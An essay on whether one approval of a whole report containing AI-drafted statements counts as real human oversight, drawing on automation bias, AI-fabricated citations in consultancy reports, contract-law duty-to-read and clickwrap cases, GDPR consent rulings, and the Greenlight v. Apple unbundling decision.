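# When one approval of a whole document counts as human oversight of its AI-generated parts

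## What a single sign-off on a partly AI-written document is meant to show

A sign-off is a recorded act of approval, such as signing a letter, clicking a button in a document system, or merging a code change into a product. Organizations have long used sign-offs to control what they send out, and many now also present them as proof that a human oversees the work of AI systems. For example, a manager might click "approve" once on a 40-page report that contains 60 factual statements drafted by an AI system, mixed in with text written by staff. The company then tells its client that a human reviewed the AI's work. Whether that is true depends on what review took place before the manager clicked.

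The report is the artifact, meaning the whole thing that someone approves. An artifact could also be a court filing, a medical note or a code change. Each of the 60 statements is an AI-generated part, a term that also covers a passage, a citation or a block of code inside the artifact. The manager's click is a bundled sign-off, a single approval of the entire artifact with no separate decisions on its parts. In a substantive review, someone who can judge the content examines what it says and is free to change or reject it. A manager has not done this if they only tidy the headings, read closely without knowing the subject, or find a mistake but have no power to hold the report back.

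### Three functions of a sign-off

The manager's click can authorize staff to send the report to the client. It can also make the manager answerable for the report, so that the manager has to explain and correct any errors. By clicking, the manager can also attest that someone examined the content.

Suppose the manager read the summary, skimmed the charts and approved the report after four minutes, although one of its 60 statements cites a study that does not exist. The staff still had permission to send the report, and the manager still has to answer for it when the client complains, but the attestation is false. The click itself creates the permission and the answerability because of the manager's position in the company, but it cannot create an examination that had not already taken place. The attestation can also be true of some parts and false of others. If the manager looked up only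 five of the statements, the approval log holds the same entry as if the manager had looked up all 60.

The distinction between approving a document and having checked it is older than AI drafting. Under the United Nations guide to its 1996 model law on electronic commerce, a signature on paper may identify a person, show an intent to be bound, endorse authorship, or associate the signer with "the content of a document written by someone else". Its list does not include having checked that content. For American food and drug records, the *Signature manifestations* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". Three of those meanings closely fit the manager's case. Approval authorizes the document, responsibility makes someone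 answerable for it, and review attests that someone checked it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes the same separation, with a category for AI-led analysis that a human reviewer has "independently checked, adopted, and owned".

A real counterpart to the example is a report that Deloitte's Australian member firm wrote for a government department for 440,000 Australian dollars. The department published it on its website in July 2025. The report cited research papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, errors that Paoli (2025) described in Fortune as allegedly AI-generated. A corrected version appeared that October, after Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, raised the alarm, by his own account in Newsday (2025). The original report was authorized for release, and the firm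 answered for it with a partial refund, but whoever approved it had either not looked up the false references or not noticed that the papers did not exist.

Other consultancies had similar problems in 2026. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organizations said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). An Accenture paper was accused of containing up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). Such cases come to light because an outsider happens to notice, so we can't tell from them how often sign-offs let errors through.

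### Why AI drafting strains the practice

Approving a whole document is easier to defend when writing it took much longer than reading it. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe how AI tools have reversed this inside companies. Someone with no expertise in a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. By their estimate, the writer once put in about 80 percent of the effort, and the reviewer now puts in more than 80 percent. Some reviewers cope by letting some problems pass. Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion with people from industry, so the percentages are impressions, not measurements.

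Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some outputs or read each one less carefully, and they miss more errors. If the load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to places such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and the institution cannot control the volume. A company that writes its own reports can control the volume, so if its managers receive more pages than they can read, it is because the company chose to produce them.

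Errors in AI text are also hard to see. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, contrasts these models with databases. A database returns nothing when it holds no matching record, but a language model usually produces an answer anyway, and the answer's tone doesn't indicate whether any evidence supports it. An editor reading a junior colleague's draft could sometimes take vague or clumsy wording as a sign that the writer was unsure of the facts, but the manager gets no such hint from the 60 statements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a signal of accuracy. An invented study with authors and a year may therefore reassure a reader more than an assertion with no citation would.

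The manager may also not know where to look, because once staff have pasted the AI's text between their own paragraphs, the document may not show which parts the AI wrote. People distinguish AI-written from human-written text with only modest accuracy. Naito argues that knowing the source helps a reader decide what kind of statement they are reading (a measurement, an expert's considered view, a guess) and so what standard to hold it to. Nobody has measured how much longer reviewing takes without that information. Labels on the AI-generated parts would let the manager focus the checking, but they also bias readers. In experiments that Naito cites, readers rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true.

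Chaturvedi and colleagues call formal sign-off "ceremonial" when reviewers don't really question the evidence and reasoning. In the literature they reviewed, they found repeated warnings that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent enough. They also found that most independent evaluation of human oversight took place under simulated conditions, so the warnings rest on less field evidence than their frequency might suggest.

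### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

More time might not solve the manager's problem. Even a manager who reads every page can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The manager may find a statement plausible and move on without checking it against the source.

Automation bias is an old phenomenon, well documented in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the European Union's AI Act mentions it by name, as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the definition convenient for lawyers but too simple as psychology, because technical, psychological, social and normative causes interact. Tight deadlines can presumably feed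 the bias, as can software design, and a manager's awareness of the bias does not remove the deadline. They also consider the bias hard to prove, because showing that it distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. Factual statements are easier to assess, since a cited study either exists or does not, and an auditor can count the false statements that a reviewer let through.

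When such an error does get out, the person who signed the approval is the easiest to identify. That person may become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

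One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing that too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had erred by acting on the information that the control room's design gave them. Elish finds the same mismatch between control and responsibility in aviation, where American rules hold the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that software controls for most of the flight. She regards this as more than scapegoating, because the blame follows from how the system divides the two, whoever is on duty.

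The manager fits this description only in part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a better fit, a reviewer who lets through a batch of wrongful account freezes while approving three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans. Under its reading of European and Indian data-protection law, the lender stays accountable whatever the reviewer clicked, and the approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed. A manager with a single 40-page report has more freedom to ask for the sources, give the checking to someone else, or refuse to sign. As the company removes those options, through deadlines or custom, the manager's position becomes more like that of Elish's operators.

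### The case for bundled sign-off and the case against it

Defenders of the bundled sign-off point out that people in charge have never checked everything they approve. An executive signs accounts that a finance department prepared, a judge signs an opinion for which a clerk did much of the research, an editor runs a story without phoning every source again, and contract law even holds people to standard terms they never read. Similarly, in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks every author of a paper to approve the final version and accept accountability for all aspects of the work, but does not ask each author to have checked all of it. Authors should know which colleagues are responsible for which parts and have confidence in those colleagues' integrity. Accountability here means making sure that questions about accuracy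 are properly investigated, which an author can honestly promise to do without having verified every table.

On this view, the manager judges whether the report answers the client's question and whether its conclusions make sense, which a line-by-line check would miss. Spending an afternoon looking up 60 statements could leave too little time or attention for that judgment. The argument also gets stronger as AI systems improve. If the system makes fewer factual mistakes than the analysts did, its unread statements are safer than theirs were, and few people objected when the analysts' statements went unread. Naito answers that in high-stakes fields the absolute number of failures matters, and that this number rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. That is a good reply for a court system or a patent office, but it has little force when one manager is approving one report.

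Opponents think the comparison leaves out the people who did the checking for the executive. Those accountants had seen the invoices, could explain a figure the next morning, and stood to lose their jobs over a false one. If an AI system drafts the 60 statements and the staff only pass them along, the manager's click may be the only human judgment any of them receives. In the same document, the ICMJE asks authors to have confidence in their co-authors' work but tells them to "carefully review and edit the result" when they use AI, because AI output can sound authoritative and be wrong, and a chatbot cannot take responsibility for it.

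*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, takes the objection further. It argues that people could oversee narrow AI because the tool returned a score on a well-defined task and they only had to decide whether the score made sense in context. General-purpose AI does the analysis itself, so the paper argues that overseeing it properly takes the same time and expertise the organization hoped to save, and that promising both the savings and the oversight is incoherent. This is probably too strong for the manager's report. Checking whether a cited study exists takes a minute or two. Checking whether it supports the statement takes longer, and checking whether the report has overlooked a better study may take as long as the original research would have.

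Defenders of the single sign-off can also add the missing checker. If an analyst has compared each of the 60 statements with its source before the report reaches the manager, the manager's single approval looks much like the executive's signature on the accounts. But the report may look the same on the manager's screen whether or not anyone has checked it.

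## Contract law: bound by terms nobody read

Defenders of the single sign-off have their oldest precedent in contract law. Under the duty to read, a contract normally binds a signer to any terms they could have read, whether or not they did. The signer can't use failure to read as a defense, but no court punishes it, so the name is slightly misleading. Defenders argue that if a signature can cover pages of unread terms, the manager's click can cover 60 unread statements.

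### The duty to read

The standard English example is *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934). Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café in Llandudno, Wales, signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading it. The machine jammed, mechanics failed to repair it, and she stopped paying her installments and sued. A clause in small print excluded any warranty that the form did not state, including the implied warranty that goods are fit for their purpose. The county court judge sided with her because the seller had not done enough to draw her attention to the clause. The seller won on appeal. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer and it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Lord Justice Maugham agreed with some regret and said he wished the contract had been in a simpler form.

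The rule protects the other party, who can see a signature but not whether the signer read the page. If signers could escape a contract by saying they hadn't read it, few written contracts would be safe. However, the rule doesn't require the drafter to write readably. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (Benoliel and Becher, 2019) applied readability tests to the sign-up agreements of 500 popular American websites and found that, on average, they were about as hard to read as academic journal articles.

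Canadian judges have made an exception for cases where the other side should know that the signer has not read the terms. In Tilden Rent-A-Car v. Clendenning (1978), a customer paid extra for a "collision damage waiver", which he understood to be comprehensive cover, and signed the rental agreement without reading it. A clause on the back, in small type so faint that it was hardly legible, removed the cover if the driver had drunk any alcohol. He hit a pole after drinking, and the company refused to pay. According to LawNow's *Whatever Happened to Tilden Rent-a-Car*, he argued that the clerk obviously knew he had not read the clause, and two judges on Ontario's Court of Appeal found in his favor. Justice Dubin wrote that companies often "know or ought to know" that a signature does not represent what the signer intends. A company in that position can't rely on harsh terms unless it first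 took reasonable steps to point them out.

The Court of Appeal for Ontario applied the same reasoning to a small business in *MacQuarie Equipment Finance Ltd. v. 2326695 Ontario Ltd. (Durham Drug Store)* (2020). Zeinab Abdulaziz, a pharmacist busy with customers, signed a lease for telemedicine equipment and initialed each page in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. She thought it was a version of a separate agreement with the telemedicine provider, which let her cancel if the provider defaulted. The lease barred her from canceling for any reason. When the telemedicine service turned out to lack regulatory approval, she stopped paying, and the leasing company sued her for about 90,000 Canadian dollars.

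The judges accepted that a signature binds people who don't read what they sign, and that a no-cancellation clause is usually ordinary. They refused to enforce this one because the broker knew which agreement she was expecting and had not pointed out the clause. Her initials on every page did not change the result, which is a concern for anyone who collects more signatures in the hope that people will read more.

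Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. The High Court of Australia criticized the Tilden decision in 2004 and reaffirmed L'Estrange.

### Llewellyn's blanket assent

Judges who hold people to unread terms still have to explain what those people agreed to. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave an influential answer in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), in a passage quoted in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014). Llewellyn argued that a buyer assents specifically to "the few dickered terms", meaning the ones the parties haggled over, and to the broad type of the transaction. For the specifics of the other clauses "there is no assent at all", only a blanket assent to whatever is on the seller's form, as long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and does not undercut the negotiated terms.

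A car buyer, for example, might agree with the dealer on the model, price and delivery date. On Llewellyn's account, the signature probably also covers a printed clause about where to send complaints, which the buyer never saw, but it doesn't cover one that lets the dealer deliver a cheaper model. This is more honest than presuming that the buyer read the form, but it works only if someone, usually a judge, later decides which terms are unreasonable.

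American judges have two main tools for this. The first is section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. It excludes a term from the agreement if the party relying on the form had reason to believe that the signer would have refused to sign had they known the term was there. Like Justice Dubin's test, it depends on what the other side had reason to believe about the signer. *The Myth of the “Opportunity to Read” in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar, 2008) explains the second, a related doctrine in insurance law. Courts protect a policyholder's reasonable expectations even where a painstaking study of the policy would have shown them to be wrong.

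The other tool is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. Courts usually consider both how the parties made the deal, including any surprise or pressure, and how one-sided the term is. Since nobody reads standard forms, surprise is easy to show, and Ben-Shahar notes that proving the term oppressive is often enough. The Ontario pharmacist's unconscionability argument failed because the leasing company had not knowingly exploited her and the lease was not unfair in itself. She won only because nobody had pointed out the clause. Ben-Shahar adds that these doctrines help non-readers in only a few circumstances and that courts enforce most unread terms.

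### What a click has to show

Online, people usually sign by clicking, often on a button whose main purpose is something else. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sorted online agreements by how the user supposedly accepts them. In a clickwrap, the user clicks a box or button that expresses agreement, and courts routinely enforce the terms. In a browsewrap, the user supposedly accepts just by using the site, and courts usually refuse to enforce the terms. Most of the disputed cases are sign-in wraps, in which a notice near a button such as "Continue" links to the terms and indicates that proceeding means accepting them. Courts then ask whether the notice was reasonably conspicuous and whether the user did something that unambiguously showed assent, but not whether the user read the notice or the terms.

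Two decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, show how much depends on whether users can easily see the notice of terms. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), people downloaded free software by clicking a "Download" button. They had to scroll past the button to see any mention of license terms, and the court held that the click did not bind them to those terms. In Meyer v. Uber (2017), a customer registered on his phone by pressing "Register" on an uncluttered payment screen. Text below the button said that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms of service, with a link in blue. The court held that he had agreed to the terms, including a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration.

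Appeals courts were still drawing this line in 2026, in two cases compared in Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026). In Tejon v. Zeus Networks, a subscriber to a video service pressed one of two large red buttons, with a link to the terms in small gray text underneath. A divided Eleventh Circuit held that this did not bind him to the terms. In Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, a man looking for mortgage offers clicked "Calculate" and then "Calculate your FREE results", each with a notice and a blue link directly below. The Sixth Circuit held him to the terms, though it called the question of whether the notice was conspicuous "close".

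Even a visible notice doesn't bind users if it doesn't explain that clicking means agreeing. In Berman v. Freedom Financial (2022), users of two websites pressed buttons labeled "Continue" or "This is correct, Continue!" near a notice in tiny gray type. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold them to the terms, partly because the notice was barely legible. The court also objected that the notice, which read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions," didn't state that pressing the button counted as agreeing.

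The same objection decided the case of Katherine Chabolla, who bought a discounted trial of a gym-class subscription in January 2020 by clicking through three screens with links to the terms. The first screen had a notice that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing, but it sat below a Facebook sign-up button, where someone entering an email address had little reason to look. The second read "By signing up you agree", although its only button was labeled "Continue". The third had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labeled "Redeem now". The majority held that none of the clicks bound her, and refused to add them together because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented because, in his view, she had seen three notices, clicked past all of them, and agreed three times.

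Judge Bybee also warned that small differences between websites would now produce opposite results. In Blackburn v. ClassPass, decided in April 2026, a federal trial judge in California sent the dispute of another customer, who had used broadly similar screens, to arbitration. One difference was that her first screen had the heading "Sign up". *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the judge for relying on what consumers would understand without citing evidence.

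Hoover v. Cleo AI, decided by a Pennsylvania trial court in May 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because the same app had used two designs. Proskauer reports that all three remaining plaintiffs had clicked "Continue" on a 2019 screen that linked to the terms without identifying what would count as accepting them. Two of them later clicked "I agree" on a 2025 screen that displayed the terms and explained the effect of the click. The court sent those two to arbitration and let the third continue the lawsuit.

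A company has a harder time proving assent when the other party never clicked to accept the terms. Thermo Fisher emailed an arbitration agreement to its employees and treated anyone who did not opt out within 45 days as having agreed. Its records showed that four emails reached Scott Rickes, a manager, but not that he opened any of them. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that he had not assented, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*.

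Courts can require a recorded act of assent without requiring anyone to read the terms. One trial court refused to enforce a dating company's terms because its website had not made users scroll through them, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025). In Wu v. Uber (2024), Emily Wu had already sued Uber over an injury when she accepted updated terms with a few clicks on her phone. New York's highest court held that the clicks formed an agreement to arbitrate, and left the arbitrator to decide whether the agreement covered her existing lawsuit.

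English judges take a similar approach. In *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered the case of a lottery player who believed an on-screen error had won her £1 million instead of £10. When she opened her account, she had ticked a box confirming that she had "read, accept and agree to be bound by" the terms. Lady Justice Andrews remarked that most people, perhaps even lawyers, don't bother to read the small print before clicking. The player lost because of what the game's rules meant, but the judge also discussed when online terms become part of a contract. The test was whether the company had done enough to bring the terms to the player's notice, whether or not she had actually read them. Onerous or unusual terms required more notice.

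### Whether blanket assent is consent

In *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), Hillman and Rachlinski defended Llewellyn's approach when online contracts were still fairly new. They accept that consumers "reliably, predictably, and completely fail to read" standard terms, and that businesses exploit this. But they think businesses usually know better than courts how to divide the risks of a sale, so refusing to enforce standard terms could hurt consumers too. They conclude that blanket assent, with unconscionability and reasonable expectations as safeguards, should govern online forms as it does paper ones.

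Margaret Jane Radin rejects the idea that agreeing to unread terms is consent. In *Boilerplate* (2013), she contrasts real bargains, which both sides choose freely, with mass-market forms, or "purported contracts", which people enter without knowing it or without being able to do anything about it. Feldman (2014), in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*, replies that contract law relies on outward conduct, not private states of mind. Feldman argues that Radin's approach would revive a discredited subjective test and upset a system in which about 99 percent of contracts consist largely of standard forms. This is a good defense of the legal rule, but it doesn't show that the person clicking considered the terms, which is what matters if the click is supposed to be evidence of review.

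Ben-Shahar thinks it is useless to give people a better chance to read contracts through earlier access, plainer wording and larger type. A consumer who finds a bad clause can't cross it out, and a competitor's form is probably no better, so reading brings only disappointment. He treats reading as a precaution that is reasonable only when the benefit justifies the effort, as it does for a short warning on a medicine packet but not for a long form. More disclosure could do harm, because once people have had the chance to read, lawmakers may feel less need to protect them in other ways. He would prefer published ratings of contracts, like restaurant ratings, or standard labels like those on food.

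Wilkinson-Ryan's experiments give some support to the worry about disclosure. In five studies using short invented scenarios, participants doubted that agreeing to fine print was meaningful consent when they thought about how people make contracts. When they instead considered a consumer harmed by an unfavorable term, they tended to say that the consumer had consented and should bear the blame, however burdensome the reading would have been. Judgments about imaginary strangers may not predict reactions in a real dispute. But colleagues who know that the manager had no time to check 60 statements could plausibly make the same switch once the client complains.

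### How far the analogy goes

Contract law supports treating the manager's click as permission to send the report and as a reason to hold the manager accountable for it. Other people need to be able to act on the approval without first finding out what the manager read, as with L'Estrange's order form.

The analogy fails when the company presents the click as evidence of checking. An arbitration clause binds a buyer because the buyer accepted it, whether or not they read it, but approval doesn't affect whether a statement about a study's findings is true. Courts can ignore whether anyone read a contract because they are deciding who bears a risk, and they must decide that even when nobody read it. Oversight, however, is supposed to reduce the risk by catching errors before the document goes out.

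Llewellyn's exception for unreasonable terms doesn't help here. Applied to the report, it would mean the manager approves all 60 statements except any that turn out to be badly wrong. That might be a fair way to assign blame later, but the client wants to know now which statements are wrong.

Unread contracts and unread reports also harm different people. An unread contract mostly harms the person who didn't read it, and a court can strike out an unfair clause and often restore that person to roughly where they would have been without it. An unread report can harm a client who relied on the company's assurance that a human had reviewed it. If the client has already closed a program because of a false statistic, correcting the report won't reopen it. Compensation may cover some of the loss, but probably less of it when an unread medical note has led a patient to take the wrong dose.

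The Tilden exception fits AI oversight better than the general rule does. A company whose logs show managers approving 40-page reports in four minutes, much like the rental clerk, has good reason to know that the person signing did not read the document properly. Justice Dubin's ruling concerned harsh contract terms and does not apply directly to a company's claims about oversight. Still, it is hard to see why a company should be able to cite such an approval to a client as proof of review.

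The online cases also suggest a way to improve the approval button. A manager who clicks "Approve" beside the words "I have opened every cited source" attests to something specific. Without those words, the meaning of the click is unclear, as it was with ClassPass's "Redeem now". Specific wording makes a false attestation easier to identify, but the attestation can still be false, as the lottery player's ticked box shows.

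Defenders of the single sign-off can reply that liability may also lead to some checking before approval, because a manager who expects to answer for errors has a reason to look for them. If a check reliably finds an error, a self-interested manager will check a statement when p × q × L > c, where p is the chance that the statement is false, q is the chance that someone later exposes a false statement, L is the manager's loss if that happens, and c is the cost of the check.

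Suppose one statement in 50 is false, a two-minute check costs $5, and the manager would lose $10,000 if a false statement were discovered. If every false statement is discovered, the expected loss is $200 per statement and the manager should check all 60. If only one false statement in a hundred is discovered, the expected loss falls to $2 and the manager has no financial reason to check any of them. The client may lose just as much from acting on a false statement in both cases.

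Contract law is a discouraging precedent for this reply, because signers have been bound by unread terms for generations and hardly anyone reads them. But a consumer like Chabolla could not cross out the arbitration clause, while the manager can delete a doubtful statement or send it back, so checking can change the outcome. Liability should therefore do more to make managers check than it has done to make consumers read, especially for errors that are quick to check and likely to surface, such as an invented citation. It is likely to work less well when a real study doesn't support the claim attached to it, since that takes longer to check and fewer outsiders will notice. If the company bears the loss, the manager may have little incentive to check unless the company passes that incentive on, for example by allowing time for checking before the deadline.

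## Laws that require separate approval for separate matters

In contract law, one signature can cover a hundred clauses. The rules are stricter in some other settings, including consent to the use of personal data in the European Union and shareholder votes in the United States. In these settings, asking for one approval of several separate matters can itself be a defect, even if nobody hid anything and every item is reasonable.

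### Consent under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits decisions made solely by automated means (Article 22). It also sets conditions for consent, one of the legal grounds on which an organization may use someone's personal data. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action.

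Article 7, *Conditions for consent*, requires the organization to be able to show that the person consented. If a request for consent is part of a written declaration that also deals with other things, such as a phone contract, Article 7(2) requires the organization to present the request so that people can clearly distinguish it from the rest. Article 7(4) concerns services that people can get only by agreeing to a use of their data that the service doesn't need, such as a flashlight app that works only for users who share their location with advertisers. Anyone judging whether the consent was free must take "utmost account" of this condition, though it doesn't automatically invalidate the consent. The EDPB (2024), the board of EU data protection regulators, cited a court ruling on such alternatives in its opinion on websites that ask users to consent or pay. Under that ruling, people who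 refuse a particular use of their data must get an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

The recitals, explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, help define what needs its own consent. Under recital 32, one consent can cover everything an organization does for the same purpose, but if there are several purposes, it needs consent for all of them. *Recital 43 Freely given consent* adds a presumption that consent is not free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would be appropriate. A shop that wants to email special offers can therefore ask once, however many software systems handle the address. If it also wants to sell the address to other companies, it should ask about that separately.

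This largely excludes Llewellyn's blanket assent. EU regulators specifically ruled out blanket acceptance of general terms and conditions as consent to data use, in guidance that the law firm Bird & Bird summarizes in *Consent*.

### Planet49: a click about something else

In September 2013 Planet49, a German online gaming company, ran a prize lottery on a website. People who entered their name and address saw two checkboxes. The first was empty, and to enter the lottery they had to tick it and agree to offers from the company's sponsors and partners. The second was already ticked and covered cookies that would track their visits to advertisers' websites. A federation of consumer organizations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred questions about the second box to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

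The CJEU ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent under either the GDPR or the directive it replaced. Consent requires active behavior. If someone leaves the box ticked, it is practically impossible to tell whether they meant to agree, because they may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box.

Planet49 also argued that people had consented to the cookies by pressing the button to enter the lottery. That click was active and deliberate, but the court rejected the argument because consent must relate specifically to the data use in question and cannot be inferred from a wish to do something else. Similarly, the manager may click "approve" deliberately, but only to get the report to the client by Friday.

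The CJEU did not decide whether Planet49 could make the first box a condition of entry, because the German court had not asked.

### Orange România: a signature under a ticked box

The mobile phone operator Orange România kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its contracts contained a clause stating that the customer had been informed of this and had consented. Sales agents ticked the box for this clause before the customers signed. In March 2018 the Romanian data protection authority fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies, because the company had not shown that the consent was valid. The company replied that, before ticking the box, the agents had explained the choice and obtained each customer's oral agreement.

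In *Orange România* (2020), the CJEU held that the company had to prove its customers' active consent. A signed contract with a ticked box was not enough without some indication that the customer had "actually read and digested" the clause. By contrast, Lord Justice Scrutton considered it immaterial in the cigarette machine case whether the signer had read the document. The clause in *Orange România* also did not appear to stand out from the others, so the Romanian court had to consider whether one signature under the whole contract could count as specific consent to that clause.

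The judges were also concerned that the contract did not mention that the company was willing to serve customers who refused the copying, and that these customers had to sign an extra form recording their refusal. The CJEU held that a company that must prove consent can't require people to take active steps to refuse, though it left the final assessment of the facts to the court in Bucharest.

An approval screen has a similar fault if approving the report takes one click but questioning a single statement requires filling in a form. It also makes sense to place the burden of proof on a company that tells its client a human reviewed the AI's statements, because the company makes the claim and controls the records that could support it.

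### Greenlight v. Apple: four amendments and one vote

Shareholders in American companies often vote by proxy, returning a card that tells someone else how to vote for them. Rule 14a-4(a)(3) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires the card to identify "each separate matter", whether or not it is related to or conditional on the others. Rule 14a-4(b)(1) requires boxes for approval, disapproval and abstention on each matter. The SEC adopted these requirements in 1992 so that shareholders could tell the board what they thought of each matter and would "not be forced to approve or disapprove a package of items".

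For its annual meeting in February 2013, Apple put four amendments to its articles of incorporation into a single proposal. One changed the provisions on directors' terms so that shareholders could elect directors by majority vote. Another removed the board's "blank check" power to issue preferred stock (which carries greater rights than common stock) without shareholder approval. The third gave the common stock a nominal value of $0.00001 a share to avoid some state fees, and the fourth made minor changes such as deleting obsolete provisions.

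Greenlight Capital, an investment firm run by David Einhorn, held 1.3 million Apple shares. Einhorn had urged Apple to issue preferred shares to its existing shareholders, so Greenlight wanted the board to keep its power to issue them. The firm supported at least two of the other amendments and asked Apple to split the proposal. Apple declined, and Greenlight sued, as did another shareholder, Brian Gralnick.

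Five days before the meeting, Judge Richard Sullivan of the federal trial court in New York blocked the vote on the proposal. He noted in *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc* (2013) that courts had rarely considered what counts as a separate matter. Following an earlier appeals decision, he treated it as a question of fact, to be decided in light of the company's documents and the SEC's apparent preference for more voting items. A company can combine "ministerial or technical" changes that don't alter shareholders' substantive rights, but every other amendment needs its own vote.

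Apple argued that it was asking shareholders only one question, whether to amend the articles. Sullivan replied that on this view the rule would catch only the most egregious packages. Apple also argued that the other amendments were too minor to need separate votes, but it also complained that delaying the nominal-value change would be a "serious financial burden". A firm that advises investors on how to vote had called the change to directors' terms the most significant of the four. Apple's view that all four amendments were good for shareholders did not help its case, because that was for the shareholders to decide.

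Sullivan stopped the vote because Greenlight and Gralnick opposed ending the blank-check power but supported other amendments in the same proposal, so voting either way would have misstated their views. Apple pointed out that shareholders could restore the power later, but Sullivan found that the "unrepresentative" vote was itself the harm, whatever the result. Money couldn't repair that harm, and the amendments would be hard to undo once shareholders had ratified them.

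The ruling was preliminary, so the judge only had to find that Apple had probably broken the rule. Greenlight dropped its lawsuit about a week later, as iClarified reported in *Greenlight Drops Lawsuit Against Apple After Achieving Desired Result* (2013). The law firm Davis Polk wrote in *Federal Court Enjoins Apples Charter Proposal for Violating SEC Unbundling Rules* that the decision was unsurprising because it matched how SEC staff had applied the rule.

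### What a single yes leaves out

The data protection cases and the Apple case both involve the question of what a single approval shows about a person's view of each part. A shareholder who can favor or oppose each of four amendments can hold any of 16 combinations of views, but a single yes-or-no vote has only two possible answers. For n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a quintillion for the manager's 60 statements. Nobody can tell from one click what the manager thought of statement 17, or whether the manager thought about it at all.

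The second concern is that someone may approve an unacceptable part of a package because the other parts are acceptable. If they can only approve or reject the whole package, it makes sense to approve it whenever the values they place on its parts add up to more than zero, even if some of those values are negative. Suppose the manager's company earns $50,000 by sending the report today, and one doubtful statement has an expected cost of $2,000. The manager will approve the report with the doubtful statement in it.

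Greenlight could not strike out one amendment, but the manager can usually delete a statement. The carrying problem is therefore serious only when the software, the deadline or the company's customs make deletion difficult, while the evidence problem remains even when deletion is easy.

Separate approvals would make the approval log more informative, but they suit voting better than review. The voting rule protects shareholders' chance to choose, so a shareholder who ticks four boxes at random has still cast four valid votes. Review requires checking the content, which a manager who ticks 60 boxes without opening a source has not done, even though the log contains 60 decisions.

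### The matching unit in an AI-written document

Sullivan's reasoning suggests that a part of the manager's report is a separate matter if a competent reviewer could reasonably accept it while rejecting the part next to it, and if the difference would matter to someone relying on the report. The fact that all the parts are in one file is no more relevant than Apple's argument that all four changes amended the same articles.

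By this test, sentences and paragraphs are poor units of approval because a single one can contain separate matters. For example, a report might say, "A 2021 study found that the program cut hospital readmissions by 12 percent, so the client should expand it." A reviewer could confirm that the study reports that figure and still think it covered too few hospitals to justify expanding the program. The recommendation depends on the statistic but needs its own decision, just as the SEC rule separates matters even when one is conditional on another.

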